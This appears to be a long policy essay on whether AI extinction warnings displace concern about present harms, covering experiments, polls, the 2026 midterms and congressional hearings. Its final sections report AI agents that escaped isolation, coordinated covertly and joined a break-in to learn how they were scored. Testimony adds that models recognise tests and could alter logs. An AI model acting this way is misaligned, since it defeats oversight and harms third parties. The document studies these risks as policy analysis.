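Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction hypothesis directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. No one took part in more than one experiment.

Participants in the main groups read five news headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read about existential risk, another about present harms such as biased decisions and misinformation, and another about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in topic but not in style.

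Everyone then rated several possible effects of AI. In Study 1, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it, which they call "capability". They later realised that this question might mix up how probable a harm is with how serious it would be. In Study 2, they therefore asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In Study 3, they asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

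The headlines about extinction raised concern about extinction. Ratings of AI's capability to cause it rose by 0.28 on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. If the distraction hypothesis is right, ratings of present harms should have fallen at the same time. The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines on those ratings, with the adjusted p-value in brackets.

| Rating of present harms | Study 1 or 2 | Study 3 |
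|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 scale | +0.18 (below 0.01), Study 1 | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability, 1 to 10 scale | not asked | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 scale | +0.36 (0.37), Study 2 | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact, 1 to 10 scale | −0.42 (0.051), Study 2 | +0.11 (0.67) |

A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce an effect at least this large, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The adjustment is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, the usual threshold would produce three or four false positives on average (69 × 0.05 = 3.45) even if the headlines had no effect.

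Six of the seven results are positive, and the only clearly significant one, from Study 1, is the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis predicts. People who read about extinction thought AI was *more* capable of causing present harms. The one negative result, a fall of 0.42 in Study 2, is in the direction the hypothesis predicts. In that study, people who read about extinction thought present harms would matter less if they happened. This result was clearly significant before the adjustment and only just missed the threshold after it.

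Hoes and Gilardi ran Study 3 three weeks later, partly to replicate their earlier findings, but this one did not hold up. The reported figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3, so the true effect in Study 3 was probably between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4. That range includes a small distraction effect, but not one as large as in Study 2. The two studies also differed in ways that might matter. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British, and each person rated only one statement of each kind, whereas the Americans in Study 3 rated all of them.

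The participants were also asked whether they supported a petition for responsible AI development and, in Study 2, rules for AI. Those answers would bear most directly on regulation, but the article's test of the distraction hypothesis uses only the measures of capability, likelihood and impact. Its evidence is therefore about what people believe, not which laws they would back. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes was more cautious than the article's title, telling the press office that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

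### Longer warnings

Reading five headlines is much less exposure than reading a long scenario or a book. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 people excerpts from three published articles about the dangers of AI and compared their views before and after. They included this "Doomsday" group mainly to check that one reading session could change people's views, and those views changed substantially. But the articles covered both major social harms and catastrophes, so the result cannot show whether concern about one displaced concern about the other.

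The rest of the experiment is relevant to Sinha's complaint that words such as "hallucinated" make a company's faulty product sound like a mind that made a mistake. Another 718 people read neutral explanations of AI, some of which used human terms, such as how models "think", while others described the same systems as mathematical tools. The wording made little or no difference to people's views, including whether they blamed the user, the developer or the AI when something went wrong. Hou and colleagues point out that years of exposure to such language might still have an effect.

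A public event at Harvard in March 2026 tested a stronger warning. Nate Soares, who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, gave a 13-minute talk based on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same questions before and after. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report that the average estimate of the risk of extinction, or of a similarly permanent loss of human power, if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The share who strongly agreed that the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

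People new to the subject changed their minds most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) similarly found that AI experts' concern rose only slightly after they read texts about AI safety, by too little to rule out chance.

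The Harvard survey had no control group, so it cannot separate the effect of the argument from the effects of answering the same questions twice or being polite to a speaker in the room. The audience was also unusual, because its median answer was already between 40% and 60% before Soares began, while AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The survey is evidence that an hour of argument can persuade newcomers, but it had no questions about fraud, jobs or bias, so it cannot show whether their new fear replaced concern about those problems.

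### Worry and attention

Psychologists who study climate change have asked the same question for longer. In 2006 Elke Weber used the idea of a "finite pool of worry" to help explain why global warming frightened people so little. The hypothesis is that people can only worry so much, so when one fear grows, others shrink. Some of the early evidence came from Argentine farmers, who worried less about the climate when they worried more about politics. The economists Matthew Kahn and Matthew Kotchen later found that when unemployment rose in an American state, people there searched Google less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment".

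The COVID-19 pandemic was a harder test because it was a frightening danger that arrived suddenly. Darrick Evensen, Lorraine Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen, and respondents considered it a bigger threat than the virus. Matthew Sisco and colleagues, including Weber, then measured worry and attention separately. People who became more worried about the pandemic tended to become more worried about climate change too, but attention to climate change fell as attention to the pandemic grew.

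If AI is similar, Hoes and Gilardi's result is unsurprising, and critics such as James O'Sullivan could still be right about institutions. A participant in an experiment can rate every harm nine out of ten, but a committee chair with one free afternoon has to choose a subject for the hearing, and an editor can lead with only one story. Legislators also hear warnings for years, along with requests from donors, party leaders and constituents, so their reaction to five headlines would reveal little about how they spend their time.

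The comparison with climate change is imperfect because a pandemic and a warming climate are separate subjects, often with different reporters and ministries, while extinction and chatbot fraud are both AI issues. For that reason, Tokson and colleagues expected fear of catastrophe to help the regulation of present harms too.

Data from 2023 allow a rough check. After the pause letter and the extinction statement that spring, people searched Google more for "algorithmic bias", "AI ethics" and "copyright" than in the preceding months. Well-known critics of the extinction warnings, including Emily Bender and Arvind Narayanan, began gaining Twitter followers faster. In August the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, and $1.1 million to the Distributed AI Research Institute.

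General excitement about AI could explain all of this, so one analysis from late 2023 used a simple statistical model to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from that of interest in AI overall. It found no clear effect on searches for most subjects, though interest in existential risk went with modestly more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and modestly fewer for copyright. These estimates are reliable only if nothing else influenced both searches about existential risk and searches for the other subjects, which is doubtful so soon after ChatGPT appeared. Foundations also take months to award a grant, so money that arrived in August may reflect decisions made before the alarm.

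The critics' best evidence from that year is the programme of the Bletchley Park summit. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects connected with existential risk, and only one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers explained that other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with present harms. But a summit has a fixed number of sessions, so one would expect some subjects to displace others there.

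### Which messages people find most compelling

Campaigners have a more practical reason to study warnings, since they have to decide what to put in an advert. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who are themselves worried about extinction, concluded in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns should talk about topics other than extinction.

An October 2025 survey tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages each on children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person saw each message about 3.3 times on average.

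Among the message themes, jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message could lower its score a lot. The mental health theme scored poorly mostly because of one message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real.

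Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and have no personal experience to compare with an AI takeover. They think the 1983 television film *The Day After* was different because viewers already knew what nuclear weapons had done to Hiroshima. They admit they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI.

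The ranking is sometimes useful to a campaigner, but it cannot show whether concern about extinction displaces concern about jobs. Each time someone picks a most compelling message, they must also pick a least compelling one, so some theme has to come last even if people find all six alarming. Suppose one person rates their concern about jobs at nine out of ten and about extinction at eight, while another rates them at four and one. Both put jobs above extinction, though the first person is far more concerned about extinction than the second is about either. To test displacement, a researcher has to raise concern about extinction and measure whether concern about jobs changes, as Hoes and Gilardi did.

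The ranking does suggest that campaigners might weaken their own campaigns by focusing on extinction. A group that can afford only one advert would collect fewer signatures with an advert about extinction than with one about jobs. If it wanted a law on safety testing or liability, it could argue for that law by describing a child harmed by a chatbot. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend this approach, but warn that it can also lead to shallow rules, such as age limits for chatbots, that do nothing about larger dangers.

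They also found that searches for "AI extinction" peaked after the May 2023 statement, though at a low level, while searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero. Searches for "AI regulation" rose noticeably only in August 2025, when the news covered the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine and a lawsuit about his use of a chatbot. Search data are volatile, and people look things up for many reasons, but the contrast is consistent with the results of the message test.

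### From concern to action

People who find a message compelling may still not act on it. In focus groups run by Trippenbach and colleagues, people worried about their jobs but rarely connected the worry with politics, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring behaviour by using real petitions. In late 2024 the researchers surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read an invented political speech that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about what AI and automation would do to the economy. Among those who read no speech, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic speech raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

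Participants could then choose a petition on Change.org. The optimistic and balanced speeches reduced the share willing to sign by about three percentage points. Battiston and colleagues conclude that turning AI into a political issue changes which policies people want but makes them less likely to mobilise, which may be why parties had avoided the subject. Across the experiment, about 43% of participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did. Nearly all other studies in this field rely on what people say, so this gap is a reason to interpret them cautiously.

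The speeches were about jobs and did not mention extinction. In the summer of 2026, the consultancy Engagious tested both kinds of warning together in focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to record their reactions as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to support its claims about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

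For the August groups, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of the July hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants had not heard about the hack, and many were horrified. Warnings of future catastrophes that had seemed like scaremongering to participants in July seemed plausible to those in August. Engagious had also changed other parts of the script, and focus groups are small, so nobody can say how much of the difference was due to the hack. The result still counts against relying on famous signatories to persuade conservatives.

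The script that worked best began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to the hack and then to catastrophe, and ended with specific rules. In that order, concern about present harms made people more willing to listen to warnings about future ones. But the July groups had already supported all six proposed rules, including incident reporting and government testing, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives preferred specific rules like these to "more regulation" in general. A campaigner who only wants an incident-reporting law may not need to mention extinction.

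Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of imaginary regulatory proposals in December 2025. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. That gap was about four times as large as the ones between government and company control or between international and national rules. People preferred safety whether the proposal dealt with AI at work, in policing or in war, and those who saw AI as risky preferred it more strongly. The link between perceived risk and support for safety is only a correlation, and the risk could be anything from a lost job to extinction. Still, if fear of AI made people indifferent to ordinary rules, it would be surprising for the most fearful people to be the keenest on safety.

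### Polls after September 2026

After Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with his warning in September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. When respondents had to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so by themselves. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 53%, little changed since March. If the September warnings had displaced everyday concerns, that share should have fallen. However, the question is broad and might not capture a drop in concern about one particular harm.

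In the same poll, 86% also supported independent safety standards for AI companies, even if these slowed development. Asked about pace, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted AI development slowed but not stopped. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), about eight in ten wanted AI kept under human control, and people in both parties worried about jobs.

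Worry about jobs has grown even though extinction has been in the news repeatedly since 2023. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) has asked American workers several times whether AI might make their own job obsolete. The share who were very or somewhat concerned fell from 24% in May 2023, days before the extinction statement, to 21% in April 2025, then rose to 30% in March 2026. The small fall would fit the distraction hypothesis and the larger rise would not, but AI changed so much over those three years that neither is a clean test.

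Fear that AI will cause human extinction has become more partisan. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. In a poll reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. If Republicans come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, they may oppose near-term measures, such as an incident-reporting law, that they would have accepted in 2023. Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between ideology and support for regulation, but they pooled seven countries and did their survey nine months before Coxon's warning.

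Polls about human extinction are hard to compare because their questions differ. In March 2026, YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned that a technology, not necessarily AI, would cause the end of the human race. Quinnipiac's figure six months later was 73%, but its question was whether future AI could potentially threaten human survival. It is more useful to compare answers within the YouGov survey, where 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, 83% about privacy and 79% about children's development.

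All these polls ask people about AI directly, which encourages them to sound concerned. Salience, meaning how important people think an issue is compared with others, is a better guide to how they will vote. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken in late May and early June. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of respondents expected extinction but left AI off the list, which is more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction.

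This poll is some of the strongest evidence against the distraction hypothesis as it applies to voters, because a fear that people don't count among their priorities is unlikely to have displaced other concerns. It is also discouraging for campaigners who expect fear of extinction to produce political pressure. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger will stay theoretical for most voters until they see effects in their own lives. The poll came before the July hack and the September warnings, so AI may have ranked higher by the autumn.

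### The November 2026 midterms

Democrats won control of Congress in the American elections of 3 November 2026, eight weeks after Coxon's resignation. About four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten said it was the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). AI was not the main issue, but candidates talked about it far more than in earlier elections, and their adverts show what professional campaigners thought would win votes.

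Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor in which Democratic campaigns used adverts about holding technology companies to account. From 2020 to 2024, Democrats and their allies ran only two adverts that mentioned Big Tech. The most common theme linked technology companies and data centres to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. Some adverts also warned of AI's dangers, promised to protect children, or connected AI with refusals to pay for health care. Tech Oversight campaigns for tougher rules on the industry and wants Democrats to keep using this message. Still, campaigns usually test a message before they spend money on it, and these mostly chose living costs and corruption.

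In South Carolina, Annie Andrews, a Democrat, defeated Senator Darlene Graham after running adverts that called Graham "Data Center Darline" (Newsweek, *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms*, 2026). Campaign groups funded by the AI industry made their biggest general-election bet on this race, and most of the Republicans they backed lost (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). Chow judged that opposition to data centres had helped to shape important races (*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, 2026).

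How many votes AI changed is much less certain. Newsweek had scored every member of Congress on AI policy, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time it published were "boosters" who favoured faster adoption. Interpreting that figure requires knowing how many of the Republicans who won were also boosters. On data centres, the average Republican in Congress leaned towards the boosters, so a general swing against Republicans would have removed many boosters even if no voter had cared about AI. To tell whether boosters lost because of their position on AI, Newsweek would need to compare them with other Republicans in similarly close races.

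The adverts suggest that warnings about extinction had not displaced ordinary complaints about AI in the campaign. Candidates had heard the September warnings and still talked mostly about data centres and bills, although many had probably planned their adverts before Coxon resigned. Attention to data centres does not help address every present harm equally. A data centre is visible from the road, and its critics can blame it for higher living costs, whereas someone rejected by biased hiring software may never find out. In November, a legislator who wanted a law on hiring software was competing for voters' attention mainly with data centres, not superintelligence.

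## What lawmakers took from the scenarios and warnings

A scenario that most voters have never heard of can still matter if the right officials read it. But people who argue about whether one had influence often mean different things by the word:

- An official reads the scenario.
- An official cites it in a speech, interview or hearing.
- An official changes position because of it. To show this, someone has to know what the official thought before.
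- A bill, an order or another official text changes because of it. The best evidence would be two drafts, one from before the drafters read the scenario and one from after.

It is fairly easy to find out whether an official has read or cited a scenario, but this is weak evidence of influence, since officials may ignore what they read or quote it to support something they already wanted. Evidence that an official changed position is much rarer, and early drafts seldom become public.

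### Vance and *AI 2027*

The most senior known reader of *AI 2027* is the American vice president, JD Vance. He mentioned it in a podcast interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025), which was mostly about religion, immigration and trade. When they came to AI, Vance said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." He meant Daniel Kokotajlo, an earlier guest on the podcast, though he had not listened to that episode.

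Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He worried that if America paused and China did not, Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

Some readers of the interview concluded that *AI 2027* had backfired. Much of its plot is a race with a Chinese company, and only the American AI turns out to be safe, so a politician could easily equate safety with an American victory. On this view, Vance came away with a reason to speed up. Others were encouraged that a vice president from an administration opposed to regulation had not ruled out a pause. He had instead raised the practical problem that each country would need to know whether the other had stopped.

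If Vance did take the scenario as a warning about China, he missed its main point. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the "race" ending first, then added the "slowdown" ending to also show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. Continuing to race China leads to extinction in the first ending, and China's government does not end up ruling the world in either.

The interview is weak evidence for both interpretations, however. Douthat brought up the pause, so Vance's answer shows only that he did not reject the idea immediately. Officials in Washington had also been talking about competition with China for years before the scenario came out in April 2025, and Vance had spoken against "excessive regulation" of AI at a summit in Paris that February.

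He also seems to have kept his own view on jobs, though *AI 2027* describes machines that replace even the people who build them. According to City Journal, he told Douthat that new technology "more often facilitates human productivity as opposed to replacing human workers", and praised self-driving lorries.

### What Vance said in 2026

If the scenario had changed Vance's position, his later statements should show it, and they did become darker in 2026. In May he told graduates of the Air Force Academy that humans must make life-and-death decisions. In early September he said he was uncomfortable about a "burial ceremony" for a retired AI model, and called using AI for marital advice "kind of satanic" (Lotz, 2026, *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI*).

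Vance still opposed the rules that AI companies were asking for. In mid-September, after Jacob Coxon's warning and Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown, he told reporters that Americans should not be scared. He said the companies' requests for regulation felt "like a bit of a Trojan horse" (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*). President Trump had already written that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

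After a White House meeting with technology executives at the end of the month, Vance complained of "doomerism". He said many Americans imagined Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, according to IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026). But he also warned that the most powerful models already posed serious cybersecurity risks. On 1 December he warned that AI could greatly increase inequality, according to the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti's *Vance warned that AI could turn Americans into "wage slaves"* (2026).

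Vance read a scenario about superintelligence and, 16 months later, was talking mostly about hacking, and soon afterwards about inequality. Fear of extinction therefore did not displace his concern about nearer problems, but that concern did not make him support tighter rules either. Some of his unease may also be political positioning. *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (Galbraith, 2026) calls it a "half-skeptical act" and a model for Republicans who want to move beyond Trumpism.

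After the White House meeting, Vance also spoke of "AI or super intelligence as we're now calling it", IANS reported. The administration had begun using "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, including the models people already use. A researcher who measured the scenarios' influence by counting officials' uses of "superintelligence" would therefore find a sharp rise in September 2026, even though Vance was dismissing the fears usually associated with the word.

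The administration's focus on national security has a similar effect. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that officials who treat America's lead in AI as a national security matter can call any slowdown dangerous. Such officials then take a warning about powerful AI as a reason to build it first.

### The June 2025 hearing

Twelve weeks after *AI 2027* appeared, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing where members discussed many of the same ideas. The transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), does not mention the scenario or its authors.

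Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, opened with the example of a woman who could speak again after a stroke because of AI. He showed a therapy chatbot encouraging a teenager who wanted to get rid of his parents, and a Chinese robot dog firing a machine gun. He then played a clip from the 1999 film *The Matrix*, in which the last humans fight an army of machines. He said the army was a form of AGI, which he defined as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities and can act without human intervention.

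He immediately added that China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI". The film and the warning about China describe different dangers, because a machine army that nobody controls would not help Beijing. Krishnamoorthi seemed to recognise both dangers, saying that no AI, American or Chinese, should be released until people knew it was safe.

One witness, Mark Beall of the advocacy group AI Policy Network, tried to separate the two dangers. He told members that the US was in an ordinary contest with China for commercial and military advantage, and also in a race towards superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time" because people might lose control of the result. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, soon combined the two again. He compared the pursuit of superintelligence to the Manhattan Project and predicted that the first country to succeed would set the rules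 for everyone else.

Fear also led some members to ask about the speed of US AI development. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". He then asked whether data centres abroad were a risk and whether too much attention to safety would slow the US down. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered that seat belts and airbags had helped to sell cars. Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank, said that putting too much emphasis on safety could "absolutely" slow the country down.

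Members and witnesses raised these measures, among others:

| Measure | Who raised it | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act: advanced chips must allow location checks, and companies must report diverted ones | John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman | Smuggling to China |
| No Adversarial AI Act: the federal government may not use Chinese or Russian models | Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi | Government data reaching China |
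| Remote Access Security Act: China may not use restricted chips through cloud services | Beall | A gap in export controls |
| AGI Safety Act: AGI must be aligned with human values and obey laws that apply to humans | Krishnamoorthi | Loss of control |
| A classified testing programme | Beall | Loss of control and AI weapons |
| More federal capacity to test models | Clark | Threats to national security, and misbehaviour such as blackmail |
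| Talks with China about superintelligence, if each side can check on the other | Beall | Loss of control |
| National rules on transparency and security at AI companies | Clark | Accidents and misuse |
| Compulsory outside checks on high-risk uses | Ro Khanna, a California Democrat | Reliance on voluntary testing |
| More data from AI companies on how their systems affect jobs | Clark | Job losses |

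Three of the four named bills in the table already had a text, and all three were meant to keep American chips or data away from China. Krishnamoorthi was still working on the fourth, the AGI Safety Act. It would be the hardest to enforce, because a court or agency would need a reliable test of whether an AI is aligned with human values, and nobody has one. Clark thought even Khanna's compulsory checks were premature, because experts had not yet agreed on the tests.

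So far this supports critics who say that talk of superintelligence leads to the wrong rules, or at least to rules about China. But Clark's forecast also supported the case for ordinary regulation. Congress was then considering a moratorium on state AI laws, and members asked whether it would help the US win. Clark expected very powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. He said that, with so little time, Congress should pass a national framework or, failing that, leave states free to act. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, hoped this would influence his colleagues' votes that week. A lawmaker who expected slow progress would have had less reason to worry about a gap of a few years after state rules ended and before federal ones began.

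The members who spoke most directly about losing control of AI also raised present harms. Besides the therapy chatbot, Krishnamoorthi showed a Chinese model writing a blog post that promoted anorexia. Jill Tokuda of Hawaii called superintelligence an existential threat and, in the same five minutes, talked about biased models and the possible loss of 10% to 20% of white-collar jobs. Shontel Brown of Ohio focused on workers in her district, and Khanna asked about young graduates who cannot find jobs.

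The hearing also shows how lawmakers can pick up a scenario's ideas without reading it. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, said he understood that AI systems would soon do their own research and in effect write their own programming, which is the central mechanism of *AI 2027*. He asked how the US could make use of this while keeping China from doing the same. Beall said the danger started with an AI able to build its successors, and Moran agreed that this was "a critical red line". Moran may have read the scenario, but he could equally have heard the idea from Anthropic or from Beall's group. Krishnamoorthi took his example from Hollywood, so he would have had a story about rogue machines even without *AI 2027*.

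### A quiet meeting in April 2026

On 16 April 2026 a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable with AI executives and academics. The meeting attracted little notice while Congress debated surveillance powers and the war with Iran. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026), a news report that a participant later posted on his website, describes how the conversation turned to catastrophe.

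Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, had no faith that Congress would act in time and imagined a crisis in ten years. Min, a California Democrat, feared a revolution once people in his district began to feel AI's effects.

Other members raised more immediate concerns. James Walkinshaw worried about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots. William Timmons asked whether using someone's likeness in AI-generated pornography should be illegal. Yassamin Ansari objected to the use of AI in the Iran war and to the energy AI consumes. John McGuire feared that an AI might refuse, on moral grounds, to let the American military use lethal force. Eric Burlison asked how districts could attract AI companies.

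Talk of destruction therefore did not keep present harms out of the discussion. But a roundtable is an easy test, because members can raise any subject without having to choose what to vote on. The journalist also chose which remarks to report, so the article doesn't show how much time each subject received.

A real product, Anthropic's recently announced model Mythos, had alarmed many of the members. Anthropic said the model was so good at breaking into computer systems that only selected customers could use it. One of the invited experts, Robert Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, said he did not think AI would kill everyone. He still wanted the federal government to fund safety research seriously, because researchers need to know much more about how the models work.

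### September 2026

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after only four months, giving up his shares. Samuel Marks, one of the colleagues who backed his warning, wrote that human extinction "could happen in the next few years".

Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action, Solender (2026) reported for Axios in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Most were Democrats, though Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted a bill he had introduced with Moran that would require developers to build in a human-operated "kill switch". Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar said they would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed a bipartisan special committee on AI. Moran asked for "deliberate, thoughtful,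 and prudent policymaking" and said the country needed AI to flourish.

In that first week, dozens of members talked about extinction, but the members who controlled the timetable were calmer. The House had only four working days left before the November elections. Its Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, planned a vote on a narrow AI bill about data centres and gave no sign of wanting anything broader. Many Democrats talked about AI as something to take up in 2027, if they won.

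Politicians also drew opposite conclusions from the fact that AI companies were asking for rules. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, thought the companies' support made regulation "so straightforward", at least compared with reducing the national debt. Vance thought it was a reason to be suspicious, and neither man's conclusion depended on whether AI would kill everyone.

Coxon's warning also made at least one Democrat more sceptical. The senior Democrat on a House committee, speaking anonymously to Solender, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." In this lawmaker's experience, people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The same lawmaker still supported one of the reforms the warning prompted, a special committee on AI, because its staff could learn the subject so that everyone else wouldn't have to.

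### Who does the reading

Members of Congress rely on staff to read long documents, and outside funders have long paid for some of that expertise. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation worried about AI catastrophes, was funding AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics told Politico that this network made distant dangers a higher priority at the expense of present harms, and that this benefited leading AI companies with links to the network. Two months later Politico reported that technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, were helping to fund other AI fellows in the Senate.

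This is some of the most concrete evidence for institutional distraction, because a fellow who helps draft a bill can change its wording without persuading any voters. But the funding shows only who had access, and someone would have to compare drafts to find out what the fellows changed. The anonymous Democrat's reluctance to spend staff time on AI suggests why offices accept such help. If Congress paid for more of its own experts, members would depend less on either group of funders.

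### What Kokotajlo asked the Senate for

On 30 September, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee led by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat. His five-minute statement described the future depicted in *AI 2027* without mentioning the scenario itself. He gave about a 50% chance that AI companies would automate their entire research process by the end of 2028. He compared people at AI companies today to managers with AI employees. After automation, he said, they would be more like the board of directors of a company that employs only AIs, and would depend on those AIs to explain what was happening.

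He also argued that misbehaviour is becoming harder to detect. AI systems increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test proves less. Researchers can often follow a model's written reasoning, but he thinks this is ending. And an AI that is very good at hacking could alter the records of what it did. Senators who accept this argument have a reason to legislate soon, since inspectors would learn less in three years than they would now.

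He made two specific requests and one general one:

- Much more transparency. Congress could enact this now. A law could oblige companies to report serious incidents and to give investigators enough time and access. Kokotajlo compared the limited inquiry at OpenAI to investigating one death at Jurassic Park without being able to ask about the other dinosaurs that had escaped.
- Less computing power for automating AI research. Congress could pass a limit now, but an agency would need time before it could enforce one.
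- Government action to slow the leading companies. This is a goal, and Congress would have to turn it into rules. Kokotajlo suggested judging success by whether progress towards automated research at Anthropic and OpenAI slows.

He offered that last measure as a way to tell a real slowdown from an attempt by the companies to capture their regulators. It answers Vance's "Trojan horse" complaint better than a promise of good intentions would. But the companies hold most of the data, so Congress would need the transparency law before anyone could use the measure.

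Hawley wanted the law to be clear about when AI companies are liable for harm, according to a viewer who commented on the published testimony. Kokotajlo agreed that this was necessary but thought it was not enough. Another viewer was surprised at how many politicians were now "saying the thing". But Hawley's preferred measure was conventional and would also help people whom AI harms in ordinary ways.

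### The Hugging Face break-in as a rival cause

Lawmakers may have been reacting to events more than to predictions. The obvious candidate is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), METR found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with each other on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test they were taking.

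Testimony from Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, partly supports this explanation. He cited the break-in as evidence that AI systems knowingly exceed their instructions and that current safety training can fail unnoticed, since the agents had apparently done reasonably well on alignment tests. He also warned that automated companies would have swarms hundreds of times larger. But he did not rely on the break-in when he described AI systems that recognise tests and the race to automate research.

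Unlike the events in *AI 2027*, the break-in was a real attack with a known victim, so governments could also act on it under existing law. California sued OpenAI over it in November, the Los Angeles Times reported.

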